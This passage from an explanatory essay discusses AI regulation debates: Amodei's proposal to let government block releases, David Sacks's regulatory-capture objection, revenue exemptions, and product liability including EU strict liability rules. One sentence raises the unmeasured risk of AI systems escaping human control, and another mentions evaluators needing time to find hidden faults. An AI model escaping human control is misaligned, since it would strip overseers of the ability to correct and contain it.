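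These measures address misplaced reassurance most directly. Amodei's plan would let the government stop a release, which METR cannot do. The closest precedent is the FAA's authority to ground aircraft, but the agency did not ground the 737 MAX until after a second crash. The power to block a release is therefore more useful with a threshold for using it. Nobody has yet tested whether a wait of 60 to 90 days gives evaluators enough time to find a hidden fault.

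*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large AI companies can absorb but businesses with many small custom models cannot. He has a point if the rules cover everyone, since compliance costs of $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

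Existing and proposed laws address much of this objection by exempting smaller companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But these exemptions leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Others fear that large companies will write rules they already meet. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Making every company wait equally long between models would slow them all, but it might also help the leader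 stay ahead. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture.

A company's motives don't determine whether a rule would work. Compulsory incident reports, for example, would be useful even if Anthropic gained from them. Regulatory capture is a bigger danger in the details, such as which incidents count, who chooses the evaluators and who can change the thresholds. The Gujarat results are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose at least the evaluators.

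Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and that Congress had passed no new AI laws since Amodei's first appeal that month.

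Sacks has suggested that fear of AI is itself the problem, telling CBS News that it was "becoming a panic". Neither Sacks nor Amodei can show that the other has misjudged the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because there is no measured rate for it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals. Under product liability, people sue companies for the harm their products cause. Strict liability rules in the EU will cover AI products sold from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. This presumption is nearly the reverse of the English one that worked against the Post Office branch managers.

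Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without telling them how, and it doesn't require a regulator to understand every model. But people sue only when they know something has harmed them, and victims of silent errors and statistical harm often don't know. Random checks and incident reports would have to reveal these failures first, or few victims would know they had a claim.
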